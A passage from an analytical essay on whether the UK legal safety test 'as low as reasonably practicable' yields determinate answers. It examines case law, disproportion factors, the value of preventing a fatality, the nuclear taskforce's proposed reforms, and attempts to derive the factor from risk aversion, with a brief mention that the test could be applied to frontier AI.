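# Whether ALARP Gives a Determinate Answer: Critiques of "As Low As Reasonably Practicable" and Their Bearing on Frontier AI

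## The ALARP test and the objection that it settles nothing

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a standard in British health and safety law and in the safety rules of several other countries. It requires whoever creates a risk, known as the duty-holder, to keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In Britain it applies to the operators of pipelines, nuclear reactors and ordinary workplaces.

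Safety scientists, economists and a 2025 review commissioned by the UK government have objected that ALARP does not give a determinate answer. They argue that two competent people can agree on the facts about a plant and still disagree about whether the law requires a particular safety measure. The objection matters for AI policy because some writers now propose applying ALARP to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), where estimates of catastrophic risk differ by orders of magnitude.

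### Origins in mining law

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the acronym ALARP. Mining statutes attached it to duties that would otherwise have been absolute, and judges had to work out what it excused. In a Commons debate on a mines and quarries bill, a speaker repeated Mr Justice Maule's illustration of a man who drops a shilling into deep water (Hansard, 1954). Some device might bring the coin up, but recovering it would take too much labour and time to be reasonably practicable.

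The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner's widow sued the Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", an underground passage. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable, as the advice charity CASCAIDr explains in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). Timber already supported half the length of the disputed section, and securing the rest would have cost little compared with the danger to life.

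Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. If there is "a gross disproportion between them", so that the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner has met the duty. Asquith did not put a number on "gross". *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), reproduces the court's further remark that cost should weigh less as the risk grows. The threshold therefore changes with the size of the risk, but the judges did not say by how much.

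The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made the phrase part of employers' general duties, which require them to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Lawyers tend to use that wording, while engineers tend to write ALARP. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two as the same test except in formal legal drafting.

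ALARP places the burden on the duty-holder. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis (CBA), an organisation expresses all costs and benefits in money and adopts a measure if the total benefits exceed the total costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure unless the costs grossly exceed the benefits. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. HSE concedes that many real decisions are much less obvious and that no simple formula will settle them.

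### Good practice and the tolerability bands

Most duty-holders never have to weigh a risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. An inspector normally starts from relevant good practice, the established controls that HSE accepts as the minimum for meeting the duty in a given situation. A duty-holder who wants to do something different has to show that it controls the risk at least as well. HSE goes back to first principles only where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit. Even then, common sense is often enough to rule out a very expensive measure that barely reduces the risk, or to require a cheap one that reduces it a good deal.

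This narrows the objection considerably. An employer with a familiar machine and a recognised standard for guarding it has a clear enough answer. But somebody still has to decide which practice is relevant. The economist John Fingleton (2025), who led the government's nuclear taskforce, gives an example in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for UK assessment with the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, the usual place in boiling water reactors. Some inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) objected, citing as good practice a 30 cm lift limit from Sizewell B, a British station of a fundamentally different design. One alternative involved a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. The ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after considerable time and expense. Fingleton chose the case to show regulators overreaching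 and tells it from the developer's side, but it also shows how the choice of relevant practice can be disputed. The developer appealed to international experience, the inspectors appealed to a British precedent, and the test provided no way to rank the two.

Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the ONR has since published a policy on the subject, in which it emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept which the law does not prescribe.

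HSE also sorts risks into three tolerability bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. Those in the middle band are tolerable if the duty-holder has reduced them to ALARP. Those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and regulators do not usually press for further reductions. HSE sets the boundaries between bands by annual risk of death, with the lower boundary at one in a million. As Fingleton points out, ALARP is law while the bands are regulators' policy, and the legal duty continues even in the lowest band. An inspector can therefore use the band to decide how hard to push, but not to determine whether the duty-holder has done enough.

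### Putting a price on risk reduction

When neither good practice nor common sense settles the matter, the duty-holder needs to measure risk and sacrifice in the same unit. British practice is to use money, through the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), which is the sum appraisers assign to reducing many small risks that together amount to one expected death.

HSE's published benchmark for the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) was about £1 million in 2001, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. UKOPA raises this in line with retail prices to about £2.5 million at 2025 values, which it regards as a minimum. HSE's own guidance on cost-benefit analysis updates the VPF differently, raising it in real terms with national income per head as well as for inflation.

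The VPF is based on how much people value small reductions in their risk of death. It is not a measure of compensation, and it is easily misread as the price of a life. HSE explains that a VPF of £1 million corresponds to an average person valuing a one-in-100,000 cut in the risk of death at about £10. If 100,000 people each pay £10, they raise £1 million and can expect one fewer death in the group, though nobody knows whose death is prevented. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, contrasts this with the rescue of trapped miners or the crew of a stricken submarine, where authorities rarely raise the question of cost. Official writers still treat the VPF as the price of a life, despite HSE's warning. Fingleton, for example, compares the cost per bat of a £100 million tunnel on the HS2 railway with what the Treasury "values a human life" at.

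Deriving the figure is harder than using it. Some economists infer it from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, and Wolff reports that such studies have produced values from $0.7 million to $16.3 million in 1997 dollars. Others ask people directly what they would pay for a small gain in safety, but people handle tiny probabilities badly and may offer more for the same reduction when it comes in two steps. To get around this, Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues asked people to value avoiding a road accident that would put them in hospital, and then asked what risk of death they would find as bad as the accident. The method works only if willingness to pay rises in strict proportion to risk. Wolff doubts that it does, since a person who would accept £1 to face a one-in-two-million chance of death can sensibly refuse £1 million to face an even chance of dying.

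With a VPF in hand, the comparison becomes a single number:

**Disproportion ratio = cost of the measure ÷ (expected deaths averted × VPF)**

Suppose a safety measure at a hypothetical plant costs £6 million and engineers expect it to avert one death over the plant's life. With the VPF rounded to £2 million, the ratio is 6 ÷ (1 × 2) = 3, so the measure costs three times what the risk reduction is worth. UKOPA's annual method gives the same result. If the plant runs for 30 years, the measure costs £200,000 a year and averts one-thirtieth of a death a year, so the cost per fatality averted is £6 million, or three times the VPF.

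Whether 3 is "gross" depends on the disproportion factor, the value above which the ratio excuses the duty-holder. UKOPA, confusingly, uses "proportion factor" for the ratio itself and "limiting value" for the threshold. HSE states in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. Its inspectors have rules of thumb that range from 2 to 10. A duty-holder may leave out the £6 million measure if the factor is 2 but must install it if the factor is 10.

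### Indeterminacy, inconsistency and uncertainty

Critics of ALARP often run together three complaints that call for different remedies.

Indeterminacy means that the rule and the facts together do not fix one answer. For example, both assessors of the £6 million measure accept the cost, the VPF and the expected death, and disagree only about the word "gross", so further study of the plant would not resolve their disagreement. Regulators and industry have conceded something close to this in the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a joint statement of principles for the nuclear sector. They accept that people may differ over what is "reasonable", and they record industry's difficulty in deciding when it has enough evidence. The American counterpart of ALARP, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), has drawn the same criticism. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed abolishing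 it after 50 years, and Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quotes the health physicist Emily Caffrey on the ambiguity that the word "reasonable" created.

Caffrey also complains that ALARA pushed companies into ever stricter protection, and Fingleton similarly describes ALARP as a ratchet. This charge of excessive strictness seems to conflict with the charge of indeterminacy, since a rule that always required more would at least be predictable. Fingleton's account of incentives partly reconciles the two. When nobody can say how much protection is enough, a duty-holder finds it cheaper to add another control than to argue with the regulator, so an open rule leads to cautious decisions.

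Inconsistency means that relevantly similar cases receive different answers. Indeterminacy need not lead to it, since a regulator could pick a factor of 3 for a given class of risk and treat every operator alike, although nothing in the law required 3. Inspectors could also apply a precise rule unevenly. Fingleton uses the word "inconsistent" of the case law, where courts state the rule differently. Some ask whether a precaution is disproportionate to the risk and others whether it is grossly disproportionate. In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires the employer only to do all that is reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds later courts. If it does, a ratio of 3 appears sufficient to excuse the duty-holder from spending the £6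 million; otherwise, the duty-holder may have to spend it.

The taskforce agreed with Mance and recommended a test of what is "proportionate". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, reports that the law firm Burges Salmon, an interested party, had submitted a substantively identical test. The recommended test would take into account the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the scale of harm, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might stop a desirable activity. These factors are not weighted, so the change would probably lower the required standard without making clear what it is.

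Ministers instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) acknowledged that the law does not define the term and aimed to finish the definition before the end of 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo reported a finding by the Centre for British Progress that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

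The objection from uncertainty concerns the inputs to the test, so no definition of "gross" would answer it. Suppose Parliament fixed the disproportion factor at 5. If engineers could say only that the £6 million measure would avert between 0.1 and 2 deaths, the ratio would lie between 30 and 1.5, and the rule would still give no verdict. HSE's explosion example has the same difficulty, though less obviously. Spending £1 million to save 150 people is an easy choice if the explosion is otherwise certain. But if its chance over the plant's life is one in 100,000, eliminating it averts 0.0015 expected deaths, worth £3,000 at a VPF of £2 million, and the ratio is above 300. HSE advises duty-holders to vary their assumptions and see whether the conclusion holds, which will show whether the answer is fragile but cannot make it less so, though better data might.

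Several things can change an ALARP answer, and the disproportion factor is only the most visible. Valuation also matters. At UKOPA's VPF, the example's ratio falls from 3 to 2.4, but it rises to about 3.75 if the expected death is spread evenly over 30 years and discounted at the 1.5% a year that HSE applies to safety benefits. The method of comparison can vary too, since *Ways of Working* allows duty-holders to argue from CBA or from multi-criteria analysis, which scores options on several scales instead of converting everything to money. The tolerability bands affect how much disproportion a regulator will expect the duty-holder to bear, and someone had to choose their boundaries. The answer can also depend on whether components are judged together or separately, because the £6 million might buy one cheap, effective component and one expensive, feeble one, with ratios on either side of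 3. The whole calculation rests on probabilities, although HSE accepts that duty-holders are likely to have limited information about how often accidents happen and how many people they would kill.

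## How large a disproportion counts as gross

Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed the disproportion factor, and HSE tells its inspectors to judge each case separately. It also tells them that the higher the risk to individuals and the worse the possible accidents, the larger the ratio of cost to benefit must be before it counts as gross. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, puts the factors that may count as gross at "upwards of 1".

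### HSE's rules of thumb

In its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station, HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's nuclear inspectors later took these figures as their starting point. The £6 million measure in the earlier example has a disproportion ratio of 3, so the operator could refuse it if it protected the public from a low risk but would have to install it if the risk were high. The case would be borderline if the measure protected workers, because 3 is the highest factor HSE proposed for them.

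Much depends on where "low" ends and "high" begins. The tolerability bands could not have marked that boundary in 1987 because, as Fingleton recounts, they grew out of a recommendation in the inquiry's own report. HSE later tied the factors to the bands in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (SPC/Perm/39), a note for inspectors of major hazards such as chemical plants. Near the broadly acceptable level, the factor is at least 1 and possibly at least 2, because HSE doubts that a ratio of 2 differs significantly from a ratio of 1 once inspectors allow for errors in the estimates. At the intolerable limit, the factor is at least 10. Between those levels, inspectors use professional judgment, but the disproportion must always be gross. Fingleton reports much the same practice in the nuclear sector, with a factor of 10 at the ONR's upper numerical level for a risk and 1 at its lower one.

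HSE describes the major-hazards figures as similar to the Sizewell ones, but they differ for workers. Major-hazards inspectors take the same approach to workers and the public, so the factor for a worker at the intolerable limit is at least 10, whereas the Sizewell figures give at most 3. If a measure to protect that worker cost 5 times its benefit, the operator could refuse it on the older figures but would have to install it on the newer ones. The newer figures also set no upper limit, so an operator with a ratio of 12 cannot be sure that 12 is enough to justify refusal, whereas under "up to 3" an operator with a ratio well above 3 knows it can refuse.

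*ALARP Evaluation* (Bowles, 2003), a paper on dam safety, records another pair of figures, which a former Director General of HSE gave orally: at least 10 for a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000, and at least 3 for 1 in a million. The sources thus generally agree on 10 for a high risk to the public. For a low risk, 1, 2 and 3 all have some official backing. The £6 million measure could be refused at 1 or 2 and is borderline at 3.

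### Between the two limits

Suppose each person protected by the £6 million measure faces a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, or 10 in a million. Suppose also that the disproportion factor is 1 at the lower limit of 1 in a million and 10 at the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. Someone still has to decide how the factor rises between the limits.

If the factor rises linearly with the risk, it is 1 + 9/11, or about 1.8, because 10 lies one-eleventh of the way from 1 to 100. If it is multiplied by the same number each time the risk grows tenfold (a straight line with both scales logarithmic), it is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. If it instead rises by equal steps each time the risk grows tenfold (a straight line with only the risk on a logarithmic scale), it is halfway between 1 and 10, or 5.5. With a ratio of 3, the operator may refuse the measure under the first method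 but must install it under the other two, though only just at 3.2.

Changing the factor at the lower limit to 2 or 3, and keeping 10 at the upper one, gives a wider spread of thresholds for the same risk:

| Factor at the lower limit | Straight line in risk | Equal multiples per tenfold rise | Equal steps per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

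At a VPF of £2 million, the most the operator must spend to avert one expected death therefore ranges from about £3.6 million to £13 million, even though the engineering facts are the same in every case.

HSE has not chosen among these curves. A straight line in risk has some appeal because it treats every extra chance in a million alike, but it keeps the factor low over most of the band and does not reach 5.5 until the risk is about 1 in 20,000. A logarithmic scale suits a band that spans two orders of magnitude, since engineers usually compare such risks by factors of ten. Bowles drew a straight line between the former Director General's two figures on a chart with a logarithmic risk axis, which gives the 6.5 in the bottom corner of the table. He did not argue for that shape over any other. A measure with a ratio of 6 would be required under his line but excused under the same kind of line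 drawn from a factor of 1.

HSE could fairly reply that it never meant anyone to interpolate. It wants the whole assessment or inspection team to make the judgment together, and suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. Both practices should reduce the influence of one inspector's temperament, and a good record of past decisions might make the answers consistent. But the answers would still not be determinate, because a team that settled on a factor of 2 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have followed the guidance as faithfully as a team that settled on 5. Fingleton complains, from the operators' side, that a regulator will often reject a proposal as not good enough and leave the duty-holder to work out what would be.

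Bowles goes further and doubts that a single threshold suits the law. Common-law courts judge each case after the event and on its own facts, so he would grade the justification for a measure as very strong, strong, moderate or poor. In his illustration, a dam owner can spend 3 million Australian dollars to cut the yearly chance of a failure that would kill 100 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. At a 6.75% discount rate, the work costs $202,500 a year. It saves $28,500 a year in expected property losses and averts 0.0095 deaths a year, which comes to about $18.3 million for each fatality averted. With a VPF of $3 million, the ratio is 6.1. Bowles grades the justification as strong, and since 6.1 is below 10, he would also expect the owner to go ahead. The grades reflect the evidence more accurately than a sharp threshold would, but someone still has to decide from the grade whether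 to do the work.

The risk estimate helps determine both the ratio and the factor. HSE accepts in its major-hazards note that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by an order of magnitude or more, and an error of that size affects the decision far more than the shape of the curve does. Suppose the £6 million measure would remove a fixed share of the risk, and the true risk is ten times the estimated 1 in 100,000. The measure then averts ten deaths, its ratio falls to 0.3, and the factor rises to 10, so the operator must clearly install it. If the true risk is a tenth of the estimate, the ratio is 30 and the factor is 1, so the operator can clearly refuse.

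HSE deals with this by leaning towards safety. Its inspectors expect "cautious best estimates", and where uncertainty is large they expect operators to adopt any measure that looks reasonable on its face. This gives an answer in more cases, but it counts some of the uncertainty twice. Bowles quotes HSE as saying that the gross margin itself partly compensates for imprecision in comparing costs and benefits. An engineer who doubles the expected deaths out of caution cuts the example's ratio from 3 to 1.5, and the inspector then applies a further margin for the same imprecision. If the factor is 2, the doubling alone is enough to make the measure required. HSE does not state how much of the factor covers imprecision and how much reflects a dislike of high risks, though some economists have tried to derive the second part from risk aversion.

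In the nuclear industry, these numbers often cannot be applied. Fingleton found that operators routinely calculate how much a safety measure reduces risk but seldom use CBA to compare that reduction with the cost, and that a large majority of their ALARP assessments rest on qualitative argument. In those cases, operators and inspectors disagree about what counts as "gross" without having a ratio to discuss. Fingleton wants operators to use CBA more widely, and gives that as a reason for clarifying the law. He is right about the connection, because an operator that has calculated a ratio of 3 needs a threshold to compare it with.

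### Whether the law requires "gross" at all

All these factors are based on the assumption that the disproportion must be gross, but judges have not agreed that it must. In *Edwards* itself, Asquith spoke of gross disproportion, while the passage that UKOPA reproduces describes only weighing the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it.

*Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) concerned hearing loss from factory noise. The claim rested on section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. Part of the argument concerned exposure to around 85 decibels, below the 90 decibels at which an official code recommended action. The Court of Appeal held that the standard of safety did not depend on what people at the time regarded as an acceptable risk. The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three to two.

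Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment in the UK Supreme Court, reasoned that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the day. He quoted Lord Hobhouse, who had said in an earlier case about machinery that "two men can legitimately hold different opinions" about whether a machine is safe. Critics of ALARP allege something similar, though Hobhouse was discussing the word "safe" rather than "reasonably practicable", and regarded the disagreement as an ordinary feature of the subject. Mance's remark about the "unjustified gloss" comes later in the judgment.

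The remark removes one threshold without supplying another. If a cost need only be disproportionate, an economist might put the factor at 1, so that any excess of cost over benefit excuses the employer. A judge might still think that spending £2.2 million to avert a death valued at £2 million is well within what is reasonable. Mance's own formula restates the question without giving a number.

Under the English rules of precedent, Lord Mance's remark binds other courts only if it formed part of the reasoning that led to the result. Lawyers disagree about whether it is binding, and both sides have reasonable arguments. The remark comes from the lead judgment of the country's highest court and concerns a phrase that the 1974 Act also uses. Mance also thought it would be strange if the older and narrower section 29(1) were more stringent than the 1974 Act, which suggests that he read the two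 together. However, the case was about a different statute. And if a workplace was safe by the standards of its time, its owner had no breach to excuse, so the Court arguably did not need to decide how the excuse works. Lord Saville agreed with Mance, but Lord Dyson wrote separately, so a later court would also want to know whether Dyson's reasons extended to the remark.

Nail, whose firm proposed a replacement for the test, treats the remark as the Court's view and presents the taskforce's recommendation as a way to implement it. HSE's guidance pages, last updated in April 2023, twelve years after *Baker*, still require gross disproportion. An operator who follows the lead judgment in the Supreme Court can therefore still fail the test that HSE inspectors apply.

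### Six considerations in place of one word

Recommendation 8 of the taskforce's November 2025 report would end this dispute by removing "gross". Ministers would make regulations under section 50 of the 1974 Act, and the test would be whether a measure is proportionate to the risk, given six considerations.

Duty-holders already weigh four of the factors in Recommendation 8: the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the scale of harm and the burden of the measure. HSE's sliding factor already responds to how likely and how bad an accident would be. For the £6 million measure, an assessor would enter the same hazard, expected death and cost as before. Asquith at least required a large imbalance before the operator could stop reducing risk. Under Recommendation 8, two assessors could agree on every factor and still differ over whether spending three times the benefit is proportionate.

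Asking whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity creates a new source of disagreement. An operator might argue that £6 million would make a small reactor uneconomic and that the country needs the electricity. The regulator would then have to decide how desirable the reactor is, and whether it had already counted the same £6 million under cost. The taskforce wants this question in the test because it thinks ALARP ignores the wider benefits of nuclear power, including the gas that a reactor saves the country from burning. Considering those benefits may well lead to better decisions, even if it gives people more to disagree about.

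Official guidance, the remaining consideration, could add more precision. A minister or regulator could publish a disproportion factor for each level of risk, and the regulations would oblige decision-makers to refer to it. Most of the precision would then come from the published table. HSE could publish one now, but without the regulations a court would be freer to disregard it. Recommendation 6 contains a sharper rule, a presumption that a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is already ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary. That would settle many low-risk cases, but not a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is above that level.

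Recommendation 8 would make the law clearer by settling for courts which side of the argument over Mance's remark to take. It would also oblige every decision-maker to address the same matters, which should make their reasons easier to compare. But it would give less help in doubtful cases. HSE pairs "gross" with a direction to err towards safety when in doubt. The taskforce would have official guidance "err on the side of proportionality", which gives no direction because proportionality is the very thing in doubt. The House of Lords held in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* (1968) that the employer must prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable, and the text of Recommendation 8 leaves that rule unchanged. The rule decides cases in which evidence is missing, but not those in which both sides accept a ratio of 3 and disagree about what the test means.

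### The promised definition

In March 2026, the UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" for the nuclear industry and to consult on the definition by the summer, but the taskforce had wanted to remove the phrase and put a laxer standard in the Act itself by June 2026. A written statement to the UK Parliament, also in March, ruled out reducing protection for workers or the public.

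Confining the definition to the nuclear industry would make the rule more determinate there but less consistent across industries. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a barristers' analysis from July, warns that Recommendation 8 as drafted could change the test for every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act. The government's version avoids that, but a nuclear operator and a chemical manufacturer with the same risk and the same £6 million measure could then face different tests under identical statutory words.

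Most progress since March has been on other parts of the programme. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) described work with ministers on a Proportionality Action Plan, a joint commitment by government, regulators and industry whose direction they were to agree in the summer. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave few details, and 39 Essex Chambers still treated Recommendation 8 as a proposal that might need legal powers from the Bill. Nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026) reported that ONR was consulting from July to September on its Safety Assessment Principles, the criteria its inspectors apply to nuclear safety cases, with a final version due in December. Those principles guide inspectors and cannot change the statutory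 test.

The regulators wrote to the Chancellor about their reforms in September. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports revised guidance on safety cases, a forum for chief executives and a more flexible approach to assessing reactor designs, but no new threshold for disproportion. Dalton Nuclear Institute's *A radical reset* likewise found little detail on how ministers would carry out the recommendations. As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have published a draft definition or the promised consultation on one, and their target is the end of the year. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) gives a date of the end of 2027 for the whole overhaul and notes concern about delays.

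Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone think the programme is going in the wrong direction. They argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government bases its case on assumption rather than evidence, plays down safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. The promise to define "gross" without reducing protection can be criticised for denying a trade-off. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, today's level of protection might correspond to a factor of 1.8 or 6.5, depending on who applies the test, and any single figure in between would reduce protection for some people and increase it for others.

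A verbal definition, such as "very much greater than the benefit", would not settle whether the £6 million measure is required. To settle that, the regulations would have to give a factor for each limit, choose a curve between them, and specify the VPF and how to estimate the risk. Ministers would then have to defend a particular number in public, which HSE and the courts have avoided doing since 1949.

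## Attempts to derive the factor from risk aversion and welfare economics

A minister who has to defend a particular disproportion factor will want a reason for it, but welfare economics seems to support only a factor of 1, the ratio of cost to benefit above which CBA rejects a measure. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, try to resolve the apparent conflict between CBA and the regulators' demand for gross disproportion. The measure in the earlier example costs £6 million and provides a risk reduction worth £2 million. Anyone who requires it has to believe either that £2 million understates the benefit or that the operator owes the people at risk something beyond the benefit.

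### Reasons to go above 1

HSE has defended the gross margin partly as an allowance for imprecise estimates, but imprecision alone does not favour spending more. Suppose engineers expect the £6 million measure to avert one death, and the true figure might equally well be half a death or one and a half. The expected benefit is still £2 million. Over many such decisions the errors roughly cancel, and an operator who always stops at a ratio of 1 does best on average. (Whether averaging makes sense when nobody knows the probabilities is a separate problem.)

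A margin is easier to justify if the errors tend to be in one direction. Engineers who overlook some routes to an accident will expect too few deaths, and if they typically miss two-thirds of the deaths, a factor of 3 corrects the estimate. But people underestimate costs too. Michael Spackman, a former Treasury economist who studied the question for HSE, gives overspending on capital projects as an example of a bias that appraisers have to remove (Spackman (2009), in *Review of the J-value literature*). If safety measures regularly cost 50% more than planned, that is a reason for a lower factor. In both cases it would be better to correct the estimate than to adjust the threshold.

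The distribution of risk is a more promising reason for the factor. CBA adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them. Thomas and Vaughan (2015) explain in *Pitfalls in the application of utility functions* that appraisers usually treat the cost of a measure as if it fell on the people it protects, even though those people rarely pay it. A factor of 3 then looks perverse, because it makes people pay £3 for safety they value at £1. In practice the operator pays, and the plant's neighbours bear a risk from which other people profit. It is reasonable to think the operator owes them more than a break-even calculation would give.

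One way to estimate what is owed to people who bear a risk is to ask what they would accept as compensation for it, instead of what they would pay to remove it. Wolff notes in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* that they usually name a higher sum. But the British VPF combines answers to both questions, asked about road injuries, so it already includes part of the allowance. The argument from distribution also suggests a higher factor for the public than for workers, because workers are paid. HSE's Sizewell figures, however, gave a lower factor for the public than for workers where the risk to the public was low.

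Spackman thinks gross disproportion has outlived its purpose as a general requirement and would like to see it "quietly retired". He reports that a House of Lords committee condemned it in 2006 and that outside experts consider it outdated now that appraisers value safety by people's own preferences. Appraisers once equated the value of a life with the output the dead person would have produced, which left out what that person would have paid to stay alive. A generous margin could have made up for this omission. HSE proposed its Sizewell factors in 1987, before the general acceptance of monetary values for small fatality risks, which Spackman dates to the 1990s. Some of the traditional factor may therefore compensate for a flaw that economists have since corrected.

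### Dread and large accidents

HSE has long doubled the VPF for deaths from cancer. Spackman calls the multiplier arbitrary and can only guess at the reasons for it. People may be willing to pay more to avoid a death they dread, officials may fear criticism, or the doubling may roughly allow for the illness before death. He also notes a reason to lower the VPF for cancer, which is that it often kills long after the exposure that caused it.

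If the £6 million measure averts a death from cancer, doubling the VPF to £4 million to reflect public dread of the disease cuts the ratio of cost to benefit from 3 to 1.5. An inspector who then raises the disproportion factor for the same reason counts the dread twice. The standard VPF comes from questions about road accidents, so there is a reasonable case for adding something for dread. The addition belongs in the VPF because a survey could establish how large it should be.

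The scale of an accident is harder to deal with. Wolff imagines a nuclear plant that is likely to explode once in 100,000 years and kill 100,000 people. Its expected toll is the same as that of a hazard that kills one person every year, but he doubts that the same framework should apply to both. He does not say which deserves more caution, because the catastrophe is both much worse and much rarer.

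Part of the case for extra spending to prevent large accidents disappears once appraisers count all the costs. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody but had enormous political and commercial consequences. Spackman would treat such consequences as costs of the accident, separate from the value of the lives. Suppose the £6 million measure also averts an expected £3 million in evacuation, clean-up and lost production. Its total benefit is then £5 million, and the ratio of its cost to its benefit is 1.2. An inspector who had been using a factor of 3 to allow for those costs would no longer need it.

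The remaining question is whether people care more about 100 deaths in one accident than about 100 deaths in separate accidents. The British evidence is indirect and comes mostly from transport. For many years the government used a higher VPF for railways than for roads, but it adopted a single value in 2003 after research showed the difference did not match the preferences of the people at risk. Spackman reports that focus groups found little difference between what individuals would pay to reduce the two risks, and concludes that aversion to early death does not depend much on how one dies.

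HSE also commissioned a study of dread, *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007). One part covered people's preferences about their own safety from causes of instant death, such as road and rail accidents. Another covered their views as citizens on victims' ages, blame and deaths that follow a long illness. The distinction matters because a person who is indifferent between dying alone and dying in a crowd may still want the state to work harder at preventing disasters.

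None of this isolates the effect of the number of people killed. Rail accidents can kill more people at once than most road accidents, but passengers also have no control over the train and have a company to blame. If people value rail and road risks equally, a large premium for multiple deaths seems unlikely, unless something else about rail travel offsets it. Spackman presumes that HSE gives extra weight to accidents with many victims because of their political impact, and contrasts them with radon in homes, which causes cancer and attracts almost no media interest.

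### A factor from the shape of the utility curve

Some writers have tried to derive the extra weight from theory. Economists describe caution about large losses with a utility function, which gives the satisfaction a person gets from each level of wealth. An extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the curve of utility against wealth flattens as wealth grows. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how fast it flattens. If the coefficient is 0, the curve is a straight line and the person cares only about expected losses, while if it is 1, utility is the logarithm of wealth.

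Suppose an owner with wealth W faces a small probability p of losing a share l of it. The expected loss is p × l × W. The most the owner would pay to remove the risk is the sum x that leaves expected utility unchanged:

ln(W − x) = p ln(W(1 − l)) + (1 − p) ln W

Subtracting ln W from both sides gives ln(1 − x/W) = p ln(1 − l). When p is small the left side is close to −x/W, so x is close to p × W × ln(1/(1 − l)). Dividing by the expected loss gives the factor:

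**Willingness to pay ÷ expected loss = ln(1/(1 − l)) ÷ l**

With a risk aversion of 2, utility is minus the reciprocal of wealth, and the same steps give a factor of 1/(1 − l). The table adds two other values of risk aversion that come up in the dispute described below.

| Share of wealth lost | Aversion 0.83 | Aversion 1 | Aversion 1.5 | Aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
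| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 18 | 100 |

Spackman works through a case from the top row, in which an owner with £10 million has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing £5 million, an expected loss of £5,000. The owner would pay £6,929 to remove the risk if their risk aversion is 1, and £9,980 if it is 2.

A regulator could justify HSE's factor of 10 for high risks by assuming an aversion of 2 and an accident that destroys 90% of the owner's wealth. With an aversion of 1, the same accident gives a factor of 2.6. The £6 million measure, with its ratio of 3, would be required in the first case and excused in the second. The algebra is sound, but the regulator still has to choose the aversion and the size of the loss, instead of choosing what "gross" means.

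The relative size of the loss depends on whose wealth the assessor considers. An accident costing £5 billion takes half the assets of a £10 billion company but only 5% of the assets of a £100 billion company. With a risk aversion of 1, the factor falls from 1.4 for the smaller company to about 1.03 for the larger one. The richer company would then owe its neighbours less protection against the same accident. For the UK as a whole, £5 billion is well under 1% of a year's income, so the factor is effectively 1.

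It is also doubtful that a factor of this kind should multiply deaths at all. The factor measures an owner's aversion to losing money, and the VPF already includes people's aversion to dying.

### The J-value

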